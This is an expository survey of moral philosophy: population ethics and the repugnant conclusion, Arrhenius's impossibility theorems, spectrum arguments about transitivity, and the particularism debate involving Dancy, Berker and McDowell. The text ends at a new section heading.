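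Arrhenius shows that the theory can rank creating a person who suffers above creating people who are happy, which he calls the sadistic conclusion. Suppose one person exists, with a welfare of 100, and we can add either two people at 1 or one person at −1, whose life is worse than no life at all. With the two happy people, the average is 34 and the value is 34 × 2.71, or about 92. With the unhappy person, the average is 49.5 and the value is 49.5 × 1.9, or about 94.

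Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson proposed subtracting a fixed amount, the critical level, from each person's welfare before adding up the results. If the critical level is 10, each person at 1.3 counts as −8.7, so a huge population of such people is very bad and the repugnant conclusion doesn't follow. But ten people at 5 count as −50 and one person at −20 counts as only −30, so this theory also sometimes implies that it is better to create the one who suffers. For any population whose members all have bad lives, it ranks some population of people with lives worth living as even worse.

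Theodore Sider described a theory that keeps mere addition and avoids the repugnant conclusion. It orders people with good lives from best off to worst off and counts each for less than the one before. If the second person counts for half as much as the first, two people at 10 are worth 10 + 5 = 15, while one person at 14 and another at 3 are worth 14 + 1.5 = 15.5. The theory therefore ranks the unequal pair higher, although their total is 17 rather than 20. Sider did not endorse the theory, because of its extreme results for distributive justice.

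Another option is to say that A and A+ are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. Incomparability also helps defend the common view that having a happy child makes the world neither better nor worse. If "neither better nor worse" meant "equally good", then having a child with a good life would be as good as having no child, and so would having the same child with an even better life. The two lives would then be equally good, which is absurd. John Broome raised this objection, which doesn't apply if having the child and having no child are incomparable.

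Incomparability also blocks the argument from A through B to a million drab lives, because A may be better than the population after B even if A is not better than B and B is not better than that population. But Ng's one-round version still implies that A is not better than a million people at 1.2, and Ng considered even this an instance of the repugnant conclusion. A theory with many incomparable outcomes also fails to settle many of the cases it was supposed to settle.

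### Arrhenius's impossibility theorems

Gustaf Arrhenius has proved six theorems that limit how far any theory for ranking populations can avoid counterintuitive implications. Each theorem takes a few conditions that look hard to deny and shows that any ranking that meets them must imply some version of the repugnant conclusion.

The second theorem is the easiest to follow, in the compact form that Thomas, in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, gives it. It has three conditions, besides the assumption that "at least as good as" is transitive:

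- **Egalitarian dominance:** if two populations are the same size and each is perfectly equal, the one with higher welfare is better.
- **Dominance addition:** making everyone who already exists better off, and also adding people with lives worth living, doesn't make an outcome worse.
- **Inequality aversion:** a loss to some better-off people is outweighed if it brings enough worse-off people up to the level to which the better-off fall.

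The proof can start from the same 1,000 people at 100. If they all rise to 101 and many people are added at 1, the result is at least as good by dominance addition. Moving everybody to 2 is at least as good again by inequality aversion, provided the added group was large enough. Raising everybody to 3 is then better by egalitarian dominance. So a huge population at 3, where lives are barely worth living, is better than 1,000 people with excellent lives.

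The original 1,000 people each lose 99 units in the levelling and the others each gain 1, so a utilitarian would require at least 99,000 others to make up for these losses. Someone who thinks large losses are especially bad might require a billion. The proof works with any finite number, so it is much more general than an objection to adding up welfare.

The theorem also answers an objection to Parfit's argument. A critic of mere addition can object that adding the islanders lowers average welfare while nobody else gains. In the theorem, the original people do gain, so the critic must hold that a change can make the world worse even though it is better for everyone who was going to exist anyway. Arrhenius usually assumes only that the change does not make things worse, and the proof then shows that the population with excellent lives is not better than the one with drab lives.

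Inequality aversion is the easiest condition to doubt, because it allows a very large loss to each of the best-off people. In later theorems, Arrhenius derives similar conditions from more modest ones. One of these is non-elitism, roughly the condition that a tiny loss in one person's welfare is acceptable if it brings enough worse-off people up to that person's new level. Repeating such trades lowers the best-off people's welfare one tiny step at a time.

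His sixth theorem, the one he favours, combines non-elitism and egalitarian dominance with two further conditions. Lifting enough people from barely worthwhile lives to excellent ones must matter at least as much as a tiny gain for one other person. And adding people with lives worth living must be at least as good as adding some very large number of people with abominable lives. Together, the four conditions imply a conclusion worse than Parfit's. Against some background population, it is better to add people with terrible lives, together with enough people whose lives are barely worth living, than to add any given number of people with excellent lives. Thomas found a mistake in the original proof and could prove only a slightly weaker version, in which the background population depends on how many terrible lives there are and how terrible they are. Thomas thinks this version is not much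 less repugnant.

Someone who rejects mere addition can also reject the condition about abominable lives. If adding drab lives can make an excellent world worse, adding enough of them might make it even worse than adding a limited number of abominable lives would. A related theorem avoids this reply by assuming only that a large enough population of abominable lives, considered by itself, is worse than any population of lives worth living. The theorem still leads to a repugnant conclusion about which people to add.

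The theorems also assume that a finite series of small steps connects an excellent life to one barely worth living. If some goods in an excellent life are so important that no amount of lesser goods can replace them, there may be a gap that small steps can't cross, and a theory could then satisfy all the other conditions. But it seems possible to turn any excellent life into a terrible one by adding one second of pain at a time, so someone who believes in the gap has to say that one of those seconds makes an enormous difference.

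### Accepting the repugnant conclusion

Some philosophers, including Huemer, think the theorems are simply good arguments for the repugnant conclusion. This fits Huemer's view that formal principles deserve more trust than judgments about cases. *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021) is a joint statement in *Utilitas* by 29 philosophers, economists and other researchers, some of whom accept the conclusion and some of whom don't. They agree that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the conclusion, and that its other properties matter and may be decisive. They also see no reason to doubt that ethics is coherent just because the conclusion follows from many plausible principles.

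The signatories give different reasons, and some reject the reasons others give. One reason is that the intuition may be unreliable. People can't grasp very large numbers, and they may fail to see how small amounts of value add up. They may also picture themselves as members of each population and prefer the one in which they would be better off, or imagine a life barely worth living as a bad life. These specific explanations of how people could go wrong are more useful than a general suspicion of intuition, but they don't obviously apply to everyone who still finds the conclusion repugnant after thinking about it for years.

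Another reason is that theories that seem to avoid the conclusion imply something similar when other people already exist. Average utilitarianism ranks populations by average welfare, so it ranks A above any number of drab lives. But suppose a million people already exist with welfare of −10. Adding 1,000 people at 100 raises the average to about −9.9, while adding a million people at 1 raises it to −4.5, so average utilitarianism implies that adding the drab lives is better.

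A third, practical reason is that the enormous populations may never be possible, and theories that disagree about them may agree about every choice that governments face. That would reassure people writing population policy, but it is less help to someone who wants a theory to be right in every possible case.

In the statement, Zuber and colleagues agree on how to judge theories, but they explicitly neither endorse nor oppose the repugnant conclusion itself. Parfit, who had spent decades trying to avoid that conclusion, wrote in 2017 that it had been a mistake to reject strong arguments merely because their conclusions were implausible. Even so, the signatories think he might never have accepted their three claims.

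### From agony to a hangnail

Spectrum arguments produce a conflict about a single life similar to the one about population size. Stuart Rachels developed these arguments in the 1990s, and Temkin (2014) presents them briefly in *Rethinking the Good*.

*The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than* (2017) describes a series of 26 pains, A to Z. Pain A is one year of agony. Each later pain is slightly less intense than the one before it but lasts twice as long. Pain Z is as mild as the discomfort of a hangnail and lasts 2²⁵ years, or about 33.6 million.

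Each pain seems worse than the one before, because it is only slightly milder and lasts twice as long. If "worse than" is transitive, the hangnail (Z) must be worse than the torture (A). Yet most people would choose the hangnail. *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox* quotes Temkin's claim that a lifelong hangnail, however long the life, would be preferable to two years of excruciating torture.

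The same argument works with numbers of people in place of years. We can replace one person's agony with slightly milder pain for two people, then with still milder pain for four, and keep doubling the number until about 33.6 million people each have a mild pain. Anyone who agrees with Scanlon that no number of disappointed football fans can outweigh Jones's electric shocks must either reject one of the small trades or explain why they don't combine into the large one.

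One response is to doubt the judgment about Z, because nobody can imagine 33.6 million years of anything, and a person who tries may be imagining a few unpleasant weeks instead. Another is to reject one of the steps. A similar chain of reasoning seems to show that nobody can become rich by receiving one penny at a time, and people rightly reject that conclusion without knowing which penny makes the difference.

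The comparison with pennies is imperfect because one penny makes almost no difference to a person's wealth, whereas doubling the length of a severe pain seems to make it much worse. If doubling the length does not outweigh a slight drop in intensity, the argument can use a thousandfold increase at each step. Anyone who rejects every version has to believe that, at some intensity, a certain length of pain is at least as bad as any length of a barely milder pain. This is hard to believe of any particular intensity, though perhaps less hard if the boundary is vague.

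### When the alternatives affect the ranking

Temkin takes seriously the possibility that "better than" isn't transitive. On what he calls the internal aspects view, an outcome's value depends only on its own features, so we could in principle give each outcome a score, and the ranking would be transitive. On the essentially comparative view, an outcome's value also depends on what we compare it with. Duration matters a lot when we compare one year of agony with two years of slightly milder agony, but it hardly counts when we compare agony with a hangnail, because intensity then matters so much. On this view, different considerations can decide different comparisons, so A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

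This explains why all the judgments about pain seem right, but it faces serious objections. Broome thinks transitivity is part of the meaning of words like "better" and "taller". Another objection is practical. Suppose someone prefers B to A+, A to B, and A+ to A because the extra lives are worth living. If they start with A+, they will pay a little to exchange it for B, a little more to exchange B for A, and more again to get A+ back, so they will have paid three times and gained nothing. They could refuse one of the trades because they see where it leads, but then their preferences between pairs of populations would no longer determine what they choose.

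Handfield argues in *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity* that the comparative view doesn't have this consequence. For instance, a meal's value might depend partly on which other meals were available, but we could still rank the meals on any one menu. The judgments about pain would then be consistent because each concerns a different set of options. But this leaves open how to rank all 26 pains when all are available. If that ranking is transitive, it must conflict either with one of the small trades or with the judgment that agony is worse than the hangnail.

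The economist Amartya Sen gave an everyday example of a choice that reasonably depends on what other options are available. A dinner guest is offered a bowl with one apple left and politely takes nothing. If there had been two apples, the guest would have taken one. Adding an apple that the guest does not take changes the choice between an apple and nothing. This violates a standard condition on rational choice, under which an option that is acceptable in a larger set stays acceptable when other options are removed.

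One can save the condition by describing the options more fully. Taking the last apple is rude and taking one of two isn't, so they count as different options for the guest. But if every change of menu creates new options, no pattern of choices could violate the condition.

A moral theory could avoid ranking outcomes and only specify which of the available options are permissible. Stewart shows that the mere addition argument still applies to such a theory under one modest assumption, path independence, which requires that the order in which someone considers the options not affect which ones are permissible. Whether an option is permissible can still depend to some extent on the alternatives. For example, having a child with a good life may be permissible when the only alternative is having no child, but impermissible when the same child could have an even better life.

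Suppose the options are A, A+ and the million people at 1.2. In line with the original judgments, A+ is permissible when A is the only alternative, only the million is permissible in a choice between it and A+, and only A is permissible in a choice between A and the million. Someone who first compares A+ with the million will eliminate A+, then compare the million with A and be left with only A. Someone who first compares A with the million will eliminate the million, then find both A and A+ permissible. The two people make the same judgments about each pair but disagree about whether A+ is permissible. Sen's guest could explain why the number of apples mattered, but it is much harder to explain why it should matter which two populations someone considers first.

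## How the same fact changes its moral force between situations

Whether Sen's dinner guest can politely take an apple depends on how many are in the bowl. W. D. Ross could easily accept that a verdict depends on the situation in this way, as long as each feature always counts in the same direction. Jonathan Dancy denies that features always do, and defends the holism of reasons, the claim that a feature that is a reason in one case may be no reason, or an opposite reason, in another.

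A remark's humour is usually a reason to make it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on particularism and generalism uses this example and adds that if the remark would also be offensive, its humour may be no reason at all. If laughing would tear the listener's fresh stitches, the humour is a reason to keep quiet.

Pleasure seems to vary in the same way. People usually have some reason to do what they would enjoy. But *Particular Reasons* (Berker, 2007) describes Tyler, who tortures a cat for fun, and his enjoyment seems to make the torture worse. The fact that an act is illegal is usually a reason not to do it, but it can be a reason to do it for someone protesting against a law that interferes in private life.

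Dancy thinks reasons for belief work like this too. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, he imagines taking a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue. The fact that something looks red is normally a reason to believe it is red, but for someone who knows they have taken the drug, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue. He thinks it would be very strange if moral reasons had a different logic from all other reasons, especially since nobody can say with confidence which reasons are the moral ones.

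A defender of Ross might answer that the usual reason is still present in these cases but something else outweighs it. But if Tyler's pleasure counted in favour of the torture, the torture would be less bad the more he enjoyed it, which most people will find hard to believe. *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* (2013), a Harvard seminar handout, points out that hedonistic utilitarians accept this implication. They can add that people who reject it are confusing Tyler's character with his act.

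The drug case is more open to dispute. According to the handout, some philosophers would say that the red appearance is still a reason to believe the thing is red, and that knowing about the drug is a stronger reason not to. The case may also be atypical, since it is hard to invent a drug that would turn someone's reason to believe that 1 + 2 = 3 into a reason to doubt it.

### Reasons, enablers and disablers

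Holism requires distinguishing the fact that is a reason from the facts that determine whether it is one. Suppose Malory freely promised to take Chris shopping. On Dancy's view, the promise is Malory's reason to go. The fact that nobody forced Malory to promise is an enabler, which isn't itself a reason but allows the promise to be one. If Chris had obtained the promise at knifepoint, the threat would be a disabler, and the promise would give Malory no reason to go.

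The absence of a knife doesn't seem to be a reason to go shopping. If Malory had promised nothing, nobody would have been holding a knife either, and that would hardly have been a reason to take Chris anywhere.

Other facts can make a reason stronger or weaker. If a woman is in trouble, her need is a reason to help her. An intensifier, such as the fact that nobody else is around, strengthens that reason. An attenuator weakens it, as the arrival of an ambulance might. Facts can also affect the roles other facts play, as when one fact enables another to be an enabler.

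Philosophers disagree about what duress does to a promise. Saprai's *Promising Under Duress* describes the dominant view, on which a coerced promise gives the coercer no right and the victim no new reason. Seana Shiffrin agrees that the coercer gains no right, but she thinks the promise can still change the victim's moral situation, at least if the victim offered it rather than the coercer dictating it. Saprai thinks she should have rejected the dominant view altogether. If Shiffrin is right, Dancy could say that the victim's initiative partly disables the disabler, which is duress. That is consistent with holism, but it raises the question of how many layers of conditions there are.

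### Fixed weights and interacting features

In an additive model, each feature has a fixed weight, and the verdict depends on the sum. Suppose being funny has a weight of 3, being offensive has −5 and a gloomy mood in the room has 0. A funny, offensive remark then scores −2, so its humour offsets part of the offence.

In an interactive model, combinations of features have their own weights. Suppose the combination of funny and offensive has a weight of −3, which cancels the humour. Funny and gloomy has a weight of 2, because a joke does more good when people need cheering up, and offensive and gloomy has a weight of 0. The combination of all three has a weight of −2, assuming an offensive joke cheers nobody up.

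| Remark | Additive score | Interactive score |
|---|---|---|
| Funny | 3 | 3 |
| Funny, in a gloomy mood | 3 | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| Offensive | −5 | −5 |
| Funny and offensive | 3 − 5 = −2 | 3 − 5 − 3 = −5 |
| Funny and offensive, in a gloomy mood | 3 − 5 = −2 | 3 − 5 − 3 + 2 − 2 = −5 |

In the interactive model, an offensive remark scores −5 whether or not it is funny. This matches Dancy's claim that its humour is no reason at all.

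The interactive model needs many more weights than an additive model. Three features have seven possible weights: one for each feature, one for each of the three pairs, and one for all three together. In general, *n* features have up to 2ⁿ − 1 weights. Ten features have up to 1,023, compared with ten in an additive model, and twenty have up to about a million.

If all 1,023 weights can take any value, the model can fit any set of verdicts about cases that differ only in those ten features. Fitting the known cases then gives no reason to trust the model on new ones, as with the curve that passes through every reading. But features may interact much less. If they interact only in pairs, the model needs 55 weights.

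An interaction can also be described in two ways. In 1903 G. E. Moore argued that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. Dancy (2003), in *Are there organic unities?*, contrasts Moore's view that each part keeps its value wherever it occurs with his own view that a part's value can change. Moore could say that the humour of an offensive joke is still worth 3 and that the combination is worth −3. Dancy would say that the humour is worth nothing there. Both descriptions give the joke the same score, so we can't choose between them by judging the joke as a whole. Dancy bases his argument for his version on the connection between values and reasons.

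In *The Significance of Value Additivity*, Brown (2020) argues that in many cases it hardly matters whether value is additive. One of his examples is the Kant-inspired view that happiness makes things better if the happy person is virtuous and worse if they are vicious. Suppose a virtuous person's life is worth 10 if happy and 2 if unhappy, while a vicious person's is worth −5 if happy and −1 if unhappy. Happiness then adds 8 to the value of the virtuous person's life and subtracts 4 from the vicious person's, so no fixed weight for happiness fits both.

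We can still reach all four values by addition if we divide the lives into stranger parts:

- not being both happy and vicious: 7
- not being both unhappy and vicious: 3
- not being both unhappy and virtuous: 0
- not being both happy and virtuous: −8

The happy virtuous person has the features worth 7, 3 and 0, for a total of 10. The happy vicious person has those worth 3, 0 and −8, for a total of −5. Hardly anyone would cite "not being both unhappy and vicious" as a reason for anything, so this breakdown doesn't help Ross. But it does mean the claim that value is additive has almost no content until someone specifies the parts.

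Schwarz defends the additive view in *Is value additive?*, starting with the things that ultimately have value, such as freedom from pain. Someone who took this approach to the joke could say that humour never had any weight of its own. The remark matters only for how much people enjoy it and how much it hurts them, and the weights of enjoyment and hurt may be constant.

### Kagan's additive fallacy

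Philosophers often test whether a feature matters by comparing two cases that differ only in that feature. In 1975 James Rachels compared Smith, who drowns his cousin, with Jones, who sets out to drown his cousin, finds him drowning and watches him die. Jones seems just as bad as Smith. Rachels concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die, so the fact that active euthanasia involves killing does not make it worse than passive euthanasia.

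The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes Shelly Kagan's objection to Rachels's assumption that if a factor matters at all, it makes a difference in every pair of cases that are otherwise alike. Kagan thinks this assumption treats an act's moral status as the sum of separate contributions, a mistake he called the additive fallacy. If features interact, a factor can matter in one pair of cases and make less difference, or none, in another.

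Suppose that killing is worth −10, a murderous motive is worth −100, and combining the two adds 10. Smith and Jones then both score −100. But a doctor with a kind motive scores −10 for killing a patient and 0 for letting the patient die. Rachels's comparison would be correct about Smith and Jones but misleading about the doctor.

The fallacy would also affect the arguments about trolleys. Even if Thomson was right that the extra track in Loop makes no major difference, a similar track might matter in combination with something else. This objection does not apply to Transplant, because if the surgeon must not kill the patient, utilitarianism is false however the features of the case combine.

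Comparisons between cases still have some value if Kagan is right. Anyone who thinks the difference between killing and letting die matters in hospitals but not in the case of the cousins ought to explain why a murderous motive cancels it. Without that explanation, appealing to an interaction between features only protects a belief from evidence. Kagan's point also doesn't support particularism by itself, because a rule for combining features can be finite without being a sum. The weights in the example about killing are such a rule.

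### Whether the reason includes its conditions

Jonathan Bennett, Roger Crisp, Brad Hooker and Joseph Raz have defended the idea that Dancy's examples give only part of the reason. On their view, Malory's full reason to go shopping is "I freely promised", which counts in favour of going in every case. The handout gives a similar analysis of a case in which someone borrows a book from a person who stole it from a library. The borrower seems to have no reason to return the book to the thief. The full reason for returning a borrowed book is that the lender rightfully owns it, and the thief does not.

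Raz argues that nothing about value is arbitrary, so if a fact is a reason in one case but not in another, some difference between the cases must explain why. He also argues that whatever affects the evaluation of an act should be part of the reasons for or against it. Crisp argues that the explanation usually involves a virtue or a vice. For example, a lie may be wrong because it is dishonest, and dishonesty always counts against an act, but not every lie is dishonest.

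Dancy replies that this strategy has no obvious stopping point. If the reason must include its enablers, it should also include whatever enables them, and it may grow until it describes nearly the whole situation. A principle that mentioned all of this would be useless to anyone making a decision. The handout answers that it is hard to think of more than three or four such conditions for any of Dancy's cases. This is a fair challenge, but failing to think of more conditions is only weak evidence that there are none.

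Garrett Cullity gives a different defence of Dancy's distinction in *Particularism and Moral Theory* (Cullity and Holton, 2002). He argues that a reason must be something that could motivate a rational person who knew the facts, and that a person's motive is their own explanation of their action. What belongs in an explanation depends on what is normal. If trees near a vineyard never flower before the grapes ripen, it would be odd to explain bird damage to the grapes by saying that the trees had not flowered, even if early flowers would have drawn the birds away.

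Similarly, someone might go to the pub simply because it will be fun. They might well have stayed at home if the fun had been sadistic, but that doesn't make the absence of sadism part of their reason for going.

This seems right about what people have in mind when they act. But a theorist who wants a standard of right action may care less about a pub-goer's motives than about everything that makes the act permissible. A complete standard would have to mention sadism, either as part of the reason or as a disabler.

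### When variation follows a principle

Even if holism is true, there may be moral principles, because a reason can depend on its circumstances in a regular way. Water boils at 100°C at sea level and at about 90°C at 3,000 metres, but this variation follows a law. Pekka Väyrynen argues that moral reasons may be similar, as do Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge. For example, the principle might be that a promise is a reason to keep it unless the promiser was under duress or promised to do something evil. On this principle, a promise is a reason in some cases and not in others, as holism requires, but we can still state the principle.

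McKeever and Ridge argue that Kant, a firmly committed generalist, held a view of this kind. On their reading, he thought that the fact that an act would make someone happy counts in its favour only if the happiness and the way of obtaining it are consistent with the categorical imperative, and otherwise doesn't count at all.

Cullity also points out that holism and the rejection of principles are independent, and that philosophers have held each without the other. Crisp and Raz deny that any finite, exceptionless principle leads from a descriptive account of a case to a moral verdict, but also deny that reasons change direction. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith believe there are such principles, and are willing to accept that some reasons change direction.

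Dancy argues that if reasons are holistic, any true moral principles would be "cosmic accidents", because nothing about reasons requires them to follow a regular pattern. This would be a problem for moral theory, since searching for principles would mean searching for coincidences.

Generalists reply that holism does not settle whether a principle is accidental. Suppose that being good is the same thing as being a pleasure that isn't malicious. Then pleasure is good in some cases and not in others, but the principle that describes this is no more accidental than the fact that water is H₂O. Dancy and many generalists would reject this account of goodness, but Dancy needs an argument against every account of that kind, and his examples about jokes and promises don't provide one.

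So holism does not establish particularism unless particularists can also show that the conditions on reasons are too many or too irregular to state. John McDowell's argument about following rules is one attempt to show this.

### Reasons that may never change

Ross's principles would still face a problem if every reason could count for an act in one situation and against it in another. Cullity defends weak particularism, the view that some descriptive facts vary in their moral force and others are constant. His example of a constant one is that an act makes other people suffer for one's own enjoyment. He thinks it would be wrong to hurt an evil megalomaniac for fun, even if doing so would save the world.

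Cullity's example also suggests how to find others. The moral force of enjoyment varies because people can enjoy good things or bad ones. Once we specify that someone enjoys something bad, such as annoying people or forcing them to do something in order to feel superior, that more specific fact always counts against the act.

Crisp suggests a simpler candidate for a constant reason, which is that causing suffering to a non-rational being always counts against an act. A vet may be right to give a dog a painful injection, but it would be better if the injection didn't hurt. When people argue that someone's suffering might not count, they often say that the person deserves it or agreed to it, and neither explanation applies to a dog.

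A holist might reply that pain sometimes does an animal good, for instance if a burnt paw teaches a puppy to stay away from the stove. McNaughton and Rawling, in *Contours of the Practical Landscape*, point out that a fact can count both for and against the same act, which helps Crisp here. On a freezing day in Moscow, the cold is a reason to wear a coat, because going without one would be uncomfortable. If a visitor wants to impress the hosts by enduring discomfort, the cold is also a reason not to wear one. Similarly, the puppy's pain could count against letting it touch the stove because it hurts, and in favour because it teaches the puppy to stay away.

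McNaughton and Rawling use the distinction to defend their claim that causing someone else undeserved harm always counts against an act. Suppose a criminal will harm several innocent people unless you harm one. The undeserved harm you would cause is now a reason to act, because it will prevent more harm of the same kind, but it is still a reason not to act. So showing that a fact counts in favour of an act doesn't show that the fact has stopped counting against it.

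Dancy has conceded that there may be a "privileged few" reasons that never change, probably including the intentional infliction of undeserved pain. But he asks why morality should need any. McNaughton and Rawling admit they have no argument that it does, but they think such reasons exist. Their existence is enough for Ross, although anyone applying a list based on "undeserved harm" would still have to judge what people deserve. Crisp's candidate requires no such judgment, so it is a better example for anyone who hopes to derive moral conclusions from non-moral descriptions.

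### Berker on what "counting in favour" means

Besides holism, particularists usually claim that no finite formula determines how the reasons in a case combine to make an act right or wrong. Berker argues that accepting both claims leaves them without a clear notion of a reason.

He compares their view to a strange version of Newton's physics. In the real theory, the gravitational pull of one particle on another depends only on their masses and the distance between them, and the total force on a particle is the vector sum of the separate pulls. In the strange version, each pull also depends on where all the other particles are, in a way no general formula describes, and no formula governs how the pulls combine. It is hard to see what "pulling to the left" means in this version, because a particle pulled to the left might not move left if that were the only pull on it, and the pull might not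 shift the total force any further to the left.

Berker considers several accounts of what makes a fact a reason for an act. On one account, a fact is a reason if it would settle the matter were no other morally relevant fact present. But that test gives the same result whichever case we begin with, so a fact that passes it is a reason in every case, contrary to holism. On another, a fact is a reason if removing it would make the act less right. Dancy rejects this account because removing one fact can change the force of the others. In his example, friendship is a reason to do a friend a favour, although doing the same favour for someone who isn't a friend might be even better.

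Most particularists would simply say that a reason counts in favour of an act. Berker uses formulas to show the assumptions behind this. Let *r*₁ and *r*₂ be the strengths of two reasons, each positive if the reason favours the act and negative if it opposes it, and suppose the right act is the one with the highest total.

| Rule for the total | Reasons of −3 and 2 | Reasons of 3 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
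| *r*₁ + *r*₂ | −1 | 5 |
| *r*₁³ + *r*₂ | −25 | 29 |
| *r*₁² + *r*₂ | 11 | 11 |
| *r*₁ × *r*₂ | −6 | 6 |

The first two rules cause no difficulty, because a reason against the act always lowers the total. Under the third, a reason of −3 adds 9 to the total, so the supposed reason against the act helps to make it right. Under the fourth, the effect of each reason depends on the sign of the other, so two reasons against the act, −3 and −2, would produce a total of 6 in its favour. It therefore makes sense to say that a reason "counts in favour" of an act only if the true rule resembles the first two. Berker thinks particularists have no evident way to know that it does if they also say that nobody could write the rule down.

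People can sometimes know the direction of an effect without a formula for its size. Doctors know that smoking makes heart attacks more likely, although they can't calculate how much it raises each patient's risk. But they learned this by comparing large numbers of smokers and non-smokers who were alike in other ways. If, as particularists hold, the force of every reason may depend on everything else in the situation, it is hard to see how they could learn from similar comparisons whether a fact counts for or against an act.

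Berker sees two ways out for particularists. They could accept a formula for combining reasons, but then they would face the kind of question they hoped to leave to other theorists, such as whether a right act must have the most total support or just enough. Or they could stop talking about individual reasons and say that the whole situation makes an act right or wrong. But then they could no longer argue from the offensive joke or the coerced promise, because those examples concern what a single fact contributes.

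## Whether moral judgment follows a pattern that can be written down

Particularists say that nobody could write down the rule that leads from the facts of a case to the right verdict. They could mean any of four things:

- There is no pattern. Right acts have nothing in common, in non-moral terms, that sets them apart from wrong ones.
- There is a pattern, but it is infinite. Some principle explains each verdict, but no finite set of principles explains them all.
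- The pattern is finite, but too long for anyone to state.
- People can state the pattern, but they need moral judgment to apply it.

If there is no pattern, or only an infinite one, a complete moral theory is impossible. Morality could still be orderly if its pattern were infinite. Arithmetic is orderly, yet Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent set of axioms that a machine could list yields every truth about whole numbers. If the pattern is finite, a complete theory exists, but it may be too long for any human to use.

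Many defenders of moral principles accept that applying them takes judgment. According to *Principled Ethics*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they include Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, who wrote a book against particularism. The review adds that the need for judgment may be specific to humans, since a very powerful computer that could survey all the relevant facts might apply the same principles mechanically.

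### McDowell on what a good person knows

*Virtue and Reason* (McDowell, 1979) starts with a kind person, who reliably acts kindly when the situation calls for it. Their reason for acting is that they see the situation requires it, which distinguishes their kindness from the blind instinct of a lioness defending her cubs. McDowell says this sensitivity is like perception and counts as knowledge, even if the person lacks the concept of kindness and thinks of the act only as "the thing to do".

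Kindness requires more than being gentle with people's feelings. Suppose a plan will upset one person, but another person has a right to go ahead with it. A truly kind person can tell when the right matters more, so kindness requires the sensitivity that makes people fair. McDowell thinks the same is true of every other pair of virtues, and concludes that a good person has a single ability to recognise what situations require.

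McDowell finds it implausible that moral judgment, for anyone with a reasonably adult moral outlook, consists in knowing general principles and deducing from them what to do once the facts are known. He argues that however subtle a moral code is, its own author would find cases where applying it mechanically seemed wrong. This could happen without the author changing their mind, because no formula could have captured their view in the first place.

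This seems to make the good person irrational, because a rational person treats like cases alike. McDowell replies that it is a prejudice to think only a principle could determine which cases are alike, and he supports this with Ludwig Wittgenstein's discussion of what it is to follow a rule.

Suppose a teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2, and the pupil writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1,000. The pupil then writes 1,004, 1,008 and 1,012, and insists that this is going on in the same way. The first 500 numbers fit both "add 2" and "add 2 up to 1,000 and 4 after that". Asking the pupil beforehand would not have helped, because the pupil would have said "I'm adding 2 each time" and might have meant the second rule by it.

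McDowell thinks our confidence that a pupil who understands the rule will give 1,002 as the next number rests on a shared human nature and way of life, which lead people to find the same things similar after similar training. He borrows the philosopher Stanley Cavell's phrase for this background, the "whirl of organism". People tend to imagine instead that the pupil's mind contains a mechanism, like clockwork, that has already settled every later step. McDowell doesn't want to undermine our confidence, but he argues that imagining such a mechanism does nothing to support it, because nothing the pupil has done so far could show that the mechanism is there.

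If even arithmetic depends on shared responses, moral judgments can depend on them and still be rational. When two people disagree about whether a remark was cruel, one may end up saying "Don't you see?" McDowell denies that this person must either know a formula they can't yet express or be wrong to think there is a correct answer. They can still make real arguments by redescribing the remark or explaining the point of calling things cruel, though these arguments will never amount to a proof.

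McDowell also has to explain how a good person chooses between several concerns without ranking them in advance. *Virtue, Reason, and Principle* (Wallace, 1991) gives the example of a driver who stops on the way home to help a stranger push a car out of a snow bank. A wish to help people in need explains why the driver stops. It would explain stopping equally well if the driver were taking a badly injured friend to hospital, but stopping would then be wrong. On McDowell's account, a good person in that situation would see the friend's injury as the fact that matters, and the stranger's trouble would be no reason to stop, not even an outweighed one.

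### What the argument about rules leaves open

Arithmetic is an awkward example for McDowell because "add 2" is a finite rule that anyone can write down, and he accepts that people can deduce each next number from it. So a practice can depend on shared responses and still have a rule that people can state. McDowell uses Wittgenstein to answer the charge that a person without a code would be irrational, but this doesn't show that no code is possible. For that claim, he relies on Aristotle's authority and on the expectation that any code will eventually go wrong. The many failed trolley principles fit this expectation, although someone might still find a better one.

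The argument also seems to apply to every concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on particularism and generalism points out that particularism would then be true wherever people use concepts, and would identify nothing distinctive about morality. It would also threaten moral theory less, because Kantians would have little to worry about if the categorical imperative had the same status as a basic rule of logic.

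The philosopher Gerald Lang distinguishes and rejects three arguments that McDowell bases on Wittgenstein's remarks. They concern the human point of view involved in moral concepts, the claim that moral concepts have no non-moral "shape", and David Hume's account of motivation. Lang concludes that Wittgenstein's remarks do not advance these disputes about the nature of morality.

Wallace does not find McDowell's objections to principles compelling either, but allows that McDowell's positive account might be better than its rivals. On the interpretation Wallace prefers, a good person resembles a connoisseur, which helps explain how someone could judge well without being able to say how. But when two moral connoisseurs disagree, we have nothing like the label on a wine bottle, which lets us check a taster's guess. Wallace thinks the connoisseur model runs into problems in modern moral life,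 and that it is too early to give up on principles.

### Shapelessness

It can be kind to tell a friend an unwelcome truth or to keep quiet about it, and to visit someone in hospital or to leave them alone to sleep. People who understand kindness can see what these acts have in common, but it is hard to describe without words like "considerate". McDowell and others infer that moral concepts are shapeless, meaning that the things they apply to form no pattern in non-moral terms. In a 1981 paper, McDowell argued that an outsider who didn't understand why a community valued kindness could not work out which new acts its members would call kind.

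The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates a weaker version of this claim from a stronger one. The weaker version is that the meaning of "kind" doesn't include any non-moral pattern. That may be true, but it doesn't rule out a pattern that someone could discover later. People used the word "water" for thousands of years before chemists found that samples of water consist mostly of H₂O.

The stronger version is that there is no such pattern to discover. Particularists need this version, and they can't establish it just by thinking about what moral words mean. A utilitarian will reply that right acts do share a non-moral feature, that of producing the most happiness. Anyone who assumes from the start that right acts share no such feature has assumed that utilitarianism is false.

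### Why a list of cases is not enough

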